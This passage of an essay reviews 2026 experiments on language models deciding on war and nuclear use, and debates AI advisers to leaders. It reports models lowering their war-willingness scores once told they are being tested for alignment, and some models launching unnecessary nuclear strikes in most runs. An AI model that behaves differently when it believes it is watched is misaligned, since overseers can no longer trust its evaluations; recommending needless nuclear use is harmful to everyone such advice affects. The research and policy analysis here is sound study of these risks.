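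A model's priorities can also change when it is told it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war meant to make another government change its policy. He varied five forecasts: the chance of success, public support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost.

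The average score was about 21, and the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models. Chupilkin then added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. The average fell to about 7, and civilian deaths now had the largest effect for 12 models. This happened mainly because success and public support counted for less. The relative weight of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

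Even the lower score is hard to defend under the just war tests, because wanting another government to change its policy is not a just cause under the Catechism. A model that applied the just cause test would have answered zero regardless of the forecasts. Most of the models treated a good chance of success as the main reason to start a war, although under the tests it is a condition for fighting a war that is already justified.

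*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested necessity more directly. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. In one version, the country was already winning and would win without a nuclear strike, so a strike was unnecessary. With English instructions, GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent of its runs.

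Claude Sonnet never launched when the instructions were in Japanese. In a separate trial with English instructions, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut its launch rate from 93 to 37 per cent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. Touchent had presented the task as an academic game and told the models that their leaders expected to win, so the high launch rates may partly reflect obedience to those instructions.

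Moral language was associated with restraint in one part of the experiment. In this version, Claude Sonnet launched in one of the 13 English runs where its answers included moral terms and in 11 of the 17 runs without them. Touchent does not claim that the moral reasoning caused the restraint, because the model produced the reasoning and the decision together.

### How much the results depend on the game

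The largest recent study found far less nuclear use than Payne did. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 76 scenarios about escalation, with real countries as the decision-makers. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers and to make a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent.

Part of this difference comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 47 per cent of the games would include at least one such choice. The rest of the difference could come from his scoring rules, his stories, or the way two models escalate in response to each other. *The Prompt War* (2025) argues that long games between models cannot isolate the simple causes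 of a decision, and this comparison supports that argument.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, but in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

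None of these experiments reproduces a government. In 1983 a false alarm had to pass through several Soviet headquarters before anyone could fire, whereas in Payne's games a model's choice took effect without a general or minister to question it. The models also faced no consequences from their choices. Payne ran only 21 games, which gives little basis for precise percentages, and Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study has not been peer reviewed.

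There is no evidence that any state lets a language model decide on nuclear war, and most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). But he added that models already advise human strategists and will do so more often.

It is also too early to say that models are more ready than people to use nuclear weapons. No people played Payne's game, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Where human data exist, the players were often very unlike real leaders. For example, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares six models with university students who had received a short briefing.

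People can be willing to use nuclear weapons when the question is hypothetical. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, a clear majority of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Leaders facing real decisions have not used nuclear weapons since 1945.

### Could an AI adviser restrain a frightened leader?

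Pope Leo and the Catholic theologians who backed Anthropic want a person to make each lethal decision and answer for it. A supporter of AI advisers can accept this and still argue that a frightened president would decide better with calm advice.

In one of Payne's games, set in a scenario that warned of an imminent nuclear attack, Claude noted on its first turn that the intelligence it had received was only moderately reliable and that acting on it could cause the war it was trying to prevent. It returned its forces to their starting positions and eventually won. Similar advice from an AI could help a president who has just received an alarm. But in another game with the same scenario and a different opponent, Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn.

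Better instructions may reduce this danger. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added short instructions about reflection and de-escalation to a wargame based on Rivera's, and reported that they substantially reduced escalation. The experiment used Mistral-7B, a small model, so it provides little evidence about the strongest systems. A government would also have to control who may change the instructions, because an official who can add them can also replace them with an order to win.

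The military cadets whom Salatino and colleagues studied shifted towards restraint when the AI favoured it, an encouraging sign that people might follow such advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that military training can reduce automation bias. That helps when the AI is wrong, but an officer who has learned to doubt it may also dismiss good advice to wait.

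A leader who wants to strike can also keep asking a model until it gives the answer he wants. If the model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of ten, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten runs will recommend it. He could then tell his cabinet that the model had recommended the threat. Staff could prevent this by recording every question and answer and showing the cabinet all of them.

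Restraint can also be the wrong advice. GPT-5.2's caution in the open-ended games encouraged its opponents to escalate. Payne's scoring exaggerated the harm this caused, but a real aggressor might also exploit an adviser that always recommended waiting. Before relying on an AI adviser, a government would need to compare leaders' decisions with and without it, in exercises that included both real attacks and false alarms. None of these nuclear experiments made that comparison. Chupilkin's result suggests that the instructions should also not tell the model it is being tested.

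The strongest case is for an AI adviser that would list reasons to doubt an alarm and peaceful measures nobody had tried, but would not recommend or rank strikes. If it wrongly advised waiting, the president could overrule it, or wait and change his mind a few minutes later, but he could not recall a launched missile. He would still make the decision and be responsible for it, and the officials who chose and tested the adviser would be responsible for faults they could have found.

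The theologians' principle would be harder to uphold if the software could block a launch. If it stopped a justified response, no person would have judged that case. Requiring a second official to agree to a launch would also create a pause, and investigators could later ask that official why he had agreed or refused.
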